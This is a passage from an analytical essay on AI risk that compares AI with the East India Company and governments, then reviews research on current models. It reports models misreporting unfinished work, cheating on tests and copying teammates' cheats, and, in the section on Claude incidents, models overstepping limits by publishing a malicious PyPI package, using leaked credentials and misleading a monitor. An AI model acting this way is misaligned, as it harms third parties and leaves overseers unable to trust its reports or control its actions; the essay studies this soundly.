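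Finally, companies face laws, competitors of their own size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and public opinion. The people behind all of these think as fast as the company's own staff. According to *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, human societies in general work this way. They rely on formal and informal institutions, rather than identical preferences, to settle which behaviour is acceptable, and people adjust accordingly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI agents still lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to other people.

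For now, AI is more dangerous than a company in this respect too, but this is the difference people can most easily change. They can pass laws, and they may be able to use some AI systems to watch others. Companies also have legal rights that AI lacks, such as the rights to own property, sign contracts and sue. Grace points out that an AI without such rights would find it harder to trade, take part in politics or build up a fortune, although it might persuade people to act for it. Lacking these rights makes AI somewhat less dangerous than a company of equal ability.

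Yudkowsky doubts that rivals would restrain a superintelligence for long. If the leading AI could speed up its own development, a two-month lead over the next project might become enormous. An agent that can destroy its rivals also has no need to bargain with them. He calls arguing from companies to superintelligence "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one it prefers. This criticism is fair when someone argues that AI must be safe because companies are, but less fair to Grace, who asks what the relevant differences are. Yudkowsky's list of differences is a good answer to her, but much of it applies only to an AI far more capable than people.

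### A company with an army

The East India Company conquered most of the Indian subcontinent, even though it consisted of people who could refuse its orders and it thought no faster than they did. It also wasn't very coherent. In 1780 Warren Hastings, its governor-general in India, fought a duel with Philip Francis, his chief opponent in Calcutta.

According to *The Anarchy* (Dalrymple, 2019), the East India Company began in London in 1600 as a business trading with Asia, but its charter allowed it to wage war, and it captured a Portuguese ship on its first voyage. After a hundred years it still had only 35 permanent employees at its head office. Its armies began as a handful of guards at its trading posts and started to grow in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India (National Army Museum).

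By then the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, was breaking up into competing states. In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Dalrymple attributes the victory as much to treachery, forged contracts, bankers and bribes as to military skill. Clive then sent the Company's treasury £2.5 million seized from Bengal's defeated rulers. In 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000. The following year the defeated emperor, Shah Alam, handed the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Within months, 250 clerks backed by 20,000 Indian soldiers effectively ruled the richest part of the empire.

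The East India Company existed to make money for its shareholders. It didn't need to value power over India for its own sake, because taxes could pay for soldiers, who could win more land to tax. Based on Carlsmith's account of instrumental convergence, we would expect this from an agent with an ordinary goal and an unusual opportunity.

By 1803, Dalrymple writes, the Company had nearly 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army. (Lower estimates put its forces at a little over 150,000 in 1805, still more than the British army had.) A table of its forces in 1845, reproduced by The Victorian Web, lists 249,399 men, more than 94% of them Indian. The soldiers' power to refuse orders therefore protected India much less than one might have hoped. The Company could not have conquered or held the country if they had refused together, but each of them needed a wage. Many of the Company's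 Indian regiments did rebel in 1857, a century after Plassey.

In *The Corporation That Changed the World*, Robins (2012) puts the deaths in the Bengal famine of 1770 at between one and ten million and blames incompetence and negligence. Dalrymple adds that high taxes then ruined the province further, and that the Company had no stake in governing it justly.

Britain's Parliament was slow to step in, partly because the Company had paid for support there. An inquiry in the 1690s found that the Company had been bribing politicians with its own shares. When Parliament later decided that the right to tax Bengal belonged to the Company, not the Crown, nearly a quarter of the members who voted held Company stock.

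The East India Company's financial trouble gave Parliament a chance to assert control over it. Tax receipts from Bengal fell far short, and by 1772 the Company had debts of £1.5 million and owed the government another £1 million in tax. It asked the Bank of England for £700,000, but the bank could raise only £200,000. As UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains, the government made a loan in 1773 on condition that the Company recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. A 1784 law set up a board of six government appointees to supervise the Company.

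After that, Parliament renewed the Company's charter for only twenty years at a time. Each renewal took away some of its commercial rights, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and had to stop all trade in 1833. Parliament replaced its rule with direct British rule in 1858, the year after the rebellion began, and the Company was wound up in 1874.

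This looks like a success for regulation only from London's point of view. Parliament could control the Company because Parliament was stronger and the Company needed its loans, warships and permission to exist. The people of Bengal had no such power over the Company. In 1803, thirty years after Parliament began to regulate it, the Company captured Delhi. Dalrymple writes that Richard Wellesley, the governor-general who directed the conquests of those years, despised the Company's commercial spirit and took his lead from a government minister. Regulation aligned the Company more closely with the British government, which often wanted conquest, but did not make it benign. A plan to control powerful AI through regulation should identify who would have power over the AI, and who would be affected by it without having any such power.

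The case is weak evidence about companies in general because it is far from a random example. Dalrymple thinks it is almost certainly the worst act of corporate violence in history. Hardly any of the millions of companies that have existed have conquered anything, but very few have had a private army, a licence to wage war and no stronger power nearby. Violence was common among those few. In 1623, for example, the forces of the rival Dutch company executed English merchants in Indonesia. Today's companies are probably peaceful in large part because governments don't let them keep armies. The East India Company never came close to ending humanity, so it doesn't refute Grace's assumption about companies. But it does show that a company can do very great harm even with some of the features meant to explain that assumption.

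### What governments need from people

If governments keep companies in check, governments are the more important example. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that the most powerful AI systems should be compared with the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have also seized great power over their own people and caused disasters. The reply describes an imaginary second Earth whose people have never formed groups larger than a family and ask us whether larger organisations would be safe. Telling them only about companies would be a mistake. The reply doesn't settle whether the record of governments strengthens or weakens the case for AI risk. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but new technology might change both.

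Most governments nevertheless provide schools, roads and courts, and do a good deal of what their citizens want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this is partly because governments need people. Citizens influence the state by voting, but also because it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in its army and offices. A state that wants a productive economy has a reason to educate its people, and one that relies on ordinary citizens as soldiers has a reason to give them rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and they may refuse an order or join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence citizens have from being needed may matter more than voting, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

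AI could remove each of these needs. If AI systems did most of the work, the state could live on taxes from AI profits. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders, and automated surveillance might allow a government to stop a protest before it began. None of this requires an AI that seeks power. Even if each system did exactly what its operators asked, people as a whole could lose influence over the institutions that govern them. Kulveit and colleagues describe milder outcomes, in which people live comfortably but have little say, and worse ones, in which they can no longer afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

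Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, offer some evidence for this. They need less tax from their citizens and can use their other income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues point to them as governments that have become less answerable to their people. Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the army and the ministries. Norway shows that good institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its people, but no country has yet lost nearly all of that dependence.

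A government's past conduct might be a poor guide to how it will treat its citizens once it relies on them less. Suppose a government could add 10% to its revenue by ignoring citizens' interests, but they would then cooperate so grudgingly that their contribution would halve. If citizens provide 60% of revenue, ignoring them costs 30% to gain 10%, so the government looks after them. Ignoring them becomes worthwhile only when their share falls below 20%. A purely selfish government could therefore behave well until then, and its good behaviour would give no warning of the change. The falling share would give some warning, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for.

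The best objection is that a gradual loss of power leaves people with most of their power at the start, when they could still use it to stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control, and that assumption does need a defence. Workers who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike, and for a long time they will also be the people who build the power stations and guard the data centres. Serious unrest could halt AI development well before AI could replace them.

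Kulveit and colleagues anticipate much of this. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Some remedies could make matters worse. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people will depend on the state for their living just as it stops depending on them.

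These replies show that resistance could fail, not that it probably will. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for a long time, but many countries now tax and restrict cigarettes heavily. Whether a similar delay would cause resistance to fail depends on how quickly AI can take over the jobs that give people their influence. People would have many chances to correct mistakes if this took fifty years, but if it took five, a well-funded campaign might only need to delay regulation through two elections.

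The argument also doesn't fully explain why states behave well. Many governments spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work. They do this partly because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old themselves, but probably also because most people think it would be wrong to abandon retired people. Officials who share that belief are restrained by disposition, and they might keep looking after citizens the state no longer needed. But it would be unwise to count on this for long if governments that cared less became richer and stronger than those that cared more.

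### The institutions that are left

Most of the institutions people meet are ones that have lasted, and those that failed may have behaved quite differently. This selection effect is called survivorship bias. A survey of today's companies would miss the East India Company and its Dutch rival, which was dissolved in 1799. Robins visited the London site where the East India Company's headquarters had stood for more than two hundred years and found no plaque or sign.

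Suppose people set up 1,000 institutions, of which 500 serve their members and 500 prey on them. Over the next century, half of the decent ones survive but only a tenth of the predatory ones do, because people desert or overthrow them. That leaves 250 decent institutions and 50 predatory ones. An observer who counted the survivors would find that 83% were decent and might conclude that people are good at designing institutions, even though only half of the original designs were decent.

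The failures distort the observer's count, but they are also part of the reason the observer lives among mostly decent institutions. Kulveit and colleagues note that past societies could commit terrible crimes, but still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Harmful ideologies also tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed. If AI allowed predatory institutions to do without people's support, they might survive as often as decent ones. In the example, there would then be 250 of each after a century, even though people had become no worse at designing institutions.

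The lesson for AI developers is that institutions can have a good record because people discarded the bad ones over a long time. This requires that people survive the failures and are able to end the institutions responsible. It can also be very slow. The East India Company ruled Bengal for 88 years after the famine of 1770.

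## How well current AI models behave, and what the record leaves out

Current AI models are the closest existing examples of the more powerful ones to come, because they came from an early version of the process that developers expect to use to build those. Foxes, presidents and trading companies came from processes that have little in common with machine training. Current models are also unusually easy to experiment on. Researchers can stop a model halfway through a task, change a line of what it has read, and replay it from there hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a historical case such as Warren Hastings's time in Calcutta.

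Even so, two AI safety researchers who know these models well reached nearly opposite verdicts on them within six months.

### Nice and somewhat naive

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) argued that models are already coming to do what their developers intend, and that today's methods will probably be enough to keep it that way. He said he was fairly convinced but not certain. He wrote that as developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning, models have become cleverer and better at following instructions, instead of acquiring goals that nobody wanted, which was the classic fear about training ever harder on an imperfect score. He finds the models "really nice and somewhat naive", like the world's smartest 12-year-old.

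Garriga-Alonso interprets even a well-known case of bad behaviour as an attempt to please. In an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, a model working as a share trader learned of a coming merger while colleagues were telling it that everyone was counting on its work. The model traded illegally on the information and covered it up. Garriga-Alonso compares it to a subordinate whose boss wants something done but would rather not ask. His best evidence is that the outcome depended almost entirely on the instructions. The rate of such behaviour was nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it.

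That is a good sign about obedience, but weaker evidence of what a model does when nobody has thought to forbid something. Clear instructions don't always work either. One reader of the essay cited Anthropic's own safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when it was told to point out that a task was impossible.

Garriga-Alonso also cites Cundy and Gleave, who trained simple lie detectors on a model's internal activity and then used them to reward the model for honesty. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. The model did not learn to fool the detectors, which kept working throughout the training even though nobody updated them. Garriga-Alonso had also seen much less reward hacking than he would have expected from reinforcement learning, and less with each new release. He adds that if you ask a model whether it is cheating, it answers that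 it is, and that cheating is bad.

Garriga-Alonso gives a good reason to doubt that today's models behave well only because they couldn't take over anyway. Models usually write out their reasoning, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and he thinks they are not yet clever enough to hide a plot there unless training teaches them to. Yet he says nobody has seen a model scheming to take over the world. If models were only waiting until they were able to take over, some of them should have written about it in their reasoning.

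How useful this is depends on how complete the written reasoning is. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with set limits and used another model to look for breaches. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, and AISI thinks its monitor may have missed some attempts. The models often didn't discuss the cheat in their chain of thought. When AISI asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, which is less candid than Garriga-Alonso suggests. Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that when Google accidentally penalised a model for openly discussing shortcuts, the shortcuts became less visible but not necessarily rarer.

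A model can cheat quickly without much thought, but planning to take over the world would require a lot of thought and would be much harder to do without writing any of it down. Chains of thought are therefore decent evidence that current models aren't plotting a takeover, but poor evidence that they aren't cutting corners.

Several readers of the essay said that their own models cut corners constantly. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned article and received invented ones, and asking for real ones only produced more inventions. Others saw this as a malfunction and not a lie, since a model that can't read a page will naturally guess at something plausible. Whatever one calls it, the errors made the answer look better than it was. (Garriga-Alonso later added a note suggesting that the post might have been naive.)

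### Work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this. The skipped parts tended to be the harder ones, where a failure would have been obvious. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't.

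When he left models to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks, they often cheated outright and didn't make this clear in their reports. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the reports sometimes misled the reviewer too, occasionally even when he had told it to look for exactly that kind of cheating. A run in which the model cheated could therefore get less done than an honest one and still look better.

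Greenblatt suspects the models have a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training because the graders couldn't check the work properly. He calls the overall pattern "apparent-success-seeking", and doesn't think the models are secretly working towards a goal of their own. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, though he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct, obviously intentional lie.

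His evidence comes mostly from two models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he admits that he uses them in unusual ways. He gives them tasks near the limit of their abilities, often hard to check, and expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of the behavior he describes. That may explain part of his disagreement with Garriga-Alonso. Both men may see models that are eager to please, but a pleasing wrong answer is harder to spot when the task is hard to check.

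Greenblatt also expected improvement. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that within a year these particular problems would be much smaller, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for 2027 models as his tasks were for 2026 models. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Much AI safety research is like that, and he expects people to hand much of it over to AI.

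*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, takes an intermediate view. It argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing stakes. In the essay's view, the best news so far is that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, because this lets developers use some models to monitor others.

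A model that skips the hard part of a job and claims to have finished is still benign by the low standard used here, since it hasn't tried to take control of anything. Greenblatt's complaint is about alignment, but it matters for the larger question because it shows that training can reward the appearance of a good result and that developers may not notice until the model is in use.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

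In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of testing 20 models for cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines results from Gray Swan's page with further results from Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

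| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and one developer's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. So machine training doesn't have a single failure rate in the way that human upbringing roughly does, and the details of the training apparently matter a lot. In its hacking exercises, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and it also thinks the rate depends heavily on how each developer trains its models.

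The low scores support Garriga-Alonso's claim that developers can reduce reward hacking, and we would expect to see them if Greenblatt's more hopeful forecasts were coming true. But they aren't conclusive, because Gray Swan tested ordinary tasks and Greenblatt's complaint was about very hard ones.

A model's rate on one test can also be a poor guide to how it will do on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an earlier version of the model at the top of the table. In simulated hacking exercises, it made attacks that nobody had authorised, and did so more often than OpenAI's previous models. (A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the victim is likely to install.)

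### Claude on the real internet

Some attacks of this kind have hit real targets. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company's much longer study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident. In each test, a model was told to hack a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of work.

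Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package, and that nobody had yet registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library that supplies most software written in Python. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all of them apparently run by security firms that check new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

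The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it, and went on to download the email addresses of the company's users and delete an account. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a stranger's machine. An unreleased research model attacked a real company but stopped when it recognised the name. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

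In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were therefore closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated, and it clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan and added signs that its target was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but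 it was about as likely as before to go ahead. But after reading a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Anthropic therefore diagnoses biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide what they had done. (The study doesn't cover a separate incident that AISI reported in its own testing of Mythos 5. The independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four.)

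But a model can mislead people without hiding anything. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. When shown only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument from honest chains of thought, since a reader would struggle to tell sincere self-deception from a sound excuse. The model's candour may also have depended on its audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the answer was private, and in 13% otherwise.

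The absence of any larger goal is good news about current models, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one. While trying to find a secret in a training exercise, Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and other people's passwords because those would help. This is a very clear small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

The models' dispositions also provided some restraint, since telling them plainly that the target was real usually stopped them. Opus 4.7 already knew its target was real, but it stopped when an added note said it had no permission. This kind of restraint is easy to get around, though, because it depends on the agent judging the situation correctly. A soldier who would never knowingly shoot a civilian may still do so if he decides under pressure that everyone in the village must be a combatant.

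### What a clean record can prove

Anthropic's newer models did better. In simulations designed to tempt models into breaking out of their test environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. How much a score of zero proves depends on the number of runs, so it doesn't by itself show that the problem has gone.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

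(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 0.1%. A model that fails an average of once in 1,000 runs would have about a one in 20 chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. If people then ran that model 10 million times, they should expect about 10,000 failures. The same test record is also consistent with a failure rate of zero. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

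This arithmetic matters little when failures do little damage. A developer can release a model that might spoil one spreadsheet in 1,000 and fix the problem when customers complain. But if a single failure could let an AI take control permanently, no feasible number of runs without a failure would justify confidence by itself. People would also need another reason, such as an understanding of why the model behaves well.

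The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of the same exercise, and the model mistook the same real company for its target in all four. Gray Swan also repeated its tests several times, but it had only 25 scenarios. If the scenario largely determines whether a model cheats, a model with a perfect score has in effect passed only 25 independent trials, however often Gray Swan repeated them. It might still cheat in up to about 11% of the situations that the scenarios represent.

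Agents that work together can make one another behave worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing each agent alone would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

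### The situations nobody tested

Even a very large number of independent runs tells us only about situations like the ones in the test. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as serious. Its figures allow three quite different estimates of how dangerous the models are:

| Where Anthropic looked | What it found | Rate |
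|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 incidents | 1 per 120 million |
| 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests where it thought internet access was possible | 3 incidents | 1 per 47,000 |
| 150 simulated runs of Mythos 5 on an exercise like the one that went wrong | A severely harmful action in 82% of runs | about 4 in 5 |

The rates don't measure exactly the same thing. The simulations counted some lesser offences, such as faking an identity, and the program that ran them was designed to provoke bad behaviour. But most of the difference probably comes from the situations. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had a task it could finish, or no way to reach anyone else's computer. Those transcripts show that the models did no harm in those situations, but they reveal very little about whether the models would do harm when stuck and connected to the internet.

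Suppose a model never fails in ordinary situations but fails 82% of the time in a rare kind of situation that comes up once in a million runs. A developer who tests it on 3,000 typical runs has a 99.7% chance of never encountering the rare situation, and will probably report a perfect score. Over 10 million runs in real use, the situation will come up about ten times, and the model will fail in about eight of them.

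Something similar happened to Anthropic. It had tested Mythos 5 extensively before release, but never on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company has since added such exercises, but it expects other gaps remain because there are too many possible situations to test them all.

Testers have to simulate the situation that matters most for this debate, one in which an AI could really take control, because nobody can safely create it. In Anthropic's replication of the hacking exercise, every model that took a severely harmful action correctly wrote that the situation was fake in some way. Researchers can't tell from those runs alone how these models would have behaved if they had believed the situation was real. The same uncertainty applies to a model that behaves perfectly in a simulation, since it may also have worked out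 that it was being tested.

### Which models reach the public

Most people meet only the models that developers decide to release. Suppose that developers train 1,000 candidate models and half of them are benign. They screen all of them, and the screening passes 95% of the benign ones and 20% of the rest. That means 475 benign models and 100 others reach the public:

475 / (475 + 100) ≈ 83%

Training alone produced benign models only half the time, but a user who tried every released model would find that 83% were benign and might conclude that training usually works. The public record leaves out the failures, so it overstates what training achieves, as it does with institutions.

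Screening is part of how models are made, so the 83% is a real figure, and it is the right one to use when deciding whether to trust a newly released model. The 50% matters to the developer, which has to keep the bad candidates while it tests them. Anthropic's incidents all happened during tests. Of the four models involved, one was an unreleased research model and one was an early version of another model.

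Developers compare versions of a model, adjust the training when they dislike the results, and try again. This has a similar effect to training 1,000 finished models and discarding half, which would be too expensive. But developers also select for qualities other than good behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, including some that rewarded only accepting failure, and one without any of these tasks. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It now believes that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The selection process may therefore have favoured the worse of the two versions.

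Some public evidence is skewed the other way, toward misbehavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from programmers. Hardly anyone posts online when an agent does its job, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. Nobody has verified the reports. An automated classifier rated about 41% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue, includes cases that combined overreach with deception, but none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs. Lists like these are still useful for learning what can go wrong.

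How much the screening helps depends mainly on how many bad models get through. With the same 1,000 candidates, half of them benign:

| Share of non-benign models that pass | Share of released models that are benign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 95% | 50% |

In the last row, the bad models pass as often as the good ones, so the screening achieves nothing. Greenblatt worries that selection could push developers in that direction. If they keep changing their training until a model looks good in use, they will favour well-behaved models, but also any that exploit flaws in training and have learned not to show it elsewhere. Both kinds would improve the public record. To see that the screening had failed, developers would have to recognise a bad model that had already passed the tests they would normally use to find it.

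## Whether good behaviour lasts as AI goes beyond human examples

Current AI models learned largely by imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless, and that may be the main reason the models aren't ruthless either. If so, their good behaviour might not last once AI systems learn to do things that nobody has shown them. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that it won't last unless someone makes a technical breakthrough first.

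Byrnes starts by asking how an AI could do something very difficult, such as running an innovative company for years or inventing a new field of science. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

Byrnes contrasts imitative learning from skilled people with consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will bring them about. People design search algorithms to maximise an objective by any available means, so he expects a consequentialist AI to be ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent it. He thinks search turns even innocent objectives into dangerous ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as certain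 as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging them.

Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, so he agrees that they are not ruthless by default. He sees two ways that things could go from here:

- Language models go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation. They then never get far beyond what people have written and never become superintelligent, and eventually somebody builds a superintelligence of another kind, which relies on search.
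- Somebody changes language models so that they can go far beyond what people have written. Byrnes thinks this would require the full power of search, and the models would then lose the feature that made them benign.

He expects the first but thinks the danger is about the same in both. If he is right, the good behaviour of current models is almost no evidence about superintelligence.

### The sealed box

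One reader thought Byrnes had skipped a more promising possibility, that a language model with reinforcement learning added might become a consequentialist with human-like goals because it started as an imitation of people. People search for ways to get what they want, and most of them aren't ruthless. The reader also asked why a good enough imitator couldn't imitate the way people invent things.

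Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world, and then someone opens the box. Humanity has in effect passed this test, since people with Stone Age brains invented language, science and industry with no outside help. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them could not. He says they are good at imitating a person called Joe both before and after he spends a month studying a new branch of mathematics. But they don't imitate how he learns it, at least not in a way that would work for a subject missing from their training data.

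The models in the box would also need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up until the whole system failed. So they would have to select ideas by whether they work, which he regards as a form of consequentialism. Over the centuries, this selection would matter more and more relative to the original human text.

The reader imagined replacing the models with intelligent adults who could remember only the past hour. They might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes, and they wouldn't become ruthless, because they would keep their social instincts. This is a good reply to the claim that selecting ideas by their results must make a mind ruthless. But it relies on those instincts staying fixed however long the box is closed, and further training could change whatever plays that role in a language model.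 The reader also thought developers could probably build a system that would pass the test, but would probably make it ruthless by accident.

### A test from mathematics

Later in 2026, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems could not have copied them from their training data, though they could have built on known methods.

This is a problem for the first of Byrnes's two possibilities. Either imitation can take a model further beyond human writing than he expected, or these systems got much of their ability from reinforcement learning and search. The second explanation seems more likely because mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from those that succeed.

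His overall argument still stands, because it allows for language models that go beyond imitation. But his view that their abilities come almost entirely from imitation now looks doubtful, and so does his guess that superintelligence will need a new kind of AI. If the systems that found the proofs relied heavily on search, developers may already be partway down the second path, which he expects to lead to ruthless AI.

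We can't learn a system's motives from a proof it found. The closest public evidence is the low cheating rates that Gray Swan found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models, though these may not be the systems that produced the proofs. Those rates suggest that a model can undergo a lot of reinforcement learning without becoming ruthless in everyday work. Byrnes could answer that such models don't yet have the full power of search. That may be true, but his prediction would be hard to test if people could say the same of every well-behaved system. An AI that ran a company for years, or founded a new science without help, and remained benign would be much stronger evidence against his prediction.

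Mathematics is a reasonable test of whether AI can go beyond human examples, but an easy one, because proofs can be checked before errors build up. Suppose a mind develops a chain of 200 ideas, each building on the one before, and each new idea has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that the whole chain is sound is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. If a checker accepts every correct idea and catches 99% of the wrong ones, that chance rises to about 96%. A proof checker is even more reliable, but business strategy and most of science have no such checker.

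Mathematics is a poor test of ruthlessness. Bribes and threats don't help prove a theorem, so a system that cares only about finding proofs has few opportunities to hurt anyone while it works on one. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless consequentialists to play chess and design computer chips. A theorem-proving system would have more opportunities to do harm if it could also acquire more computing power, or exploit a fault in the proof checker instead of finding a real proof.

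Outside mathematics, developers often have to rely on graders that make mistakes, so we should look there for signs that training is weakening good behaviour.

### How strong is the human starting point?

Byrnes distinguishes two groups of people who worry about AI catastrophe. His own group expects ruthless superintelligence by default. A larger group, which he loosely associates with Anthropic's staff, puts the chance of human extinction between 5% and 50%, and expects ruthlessness only if something goes wrong, such as a reckless race between developers.

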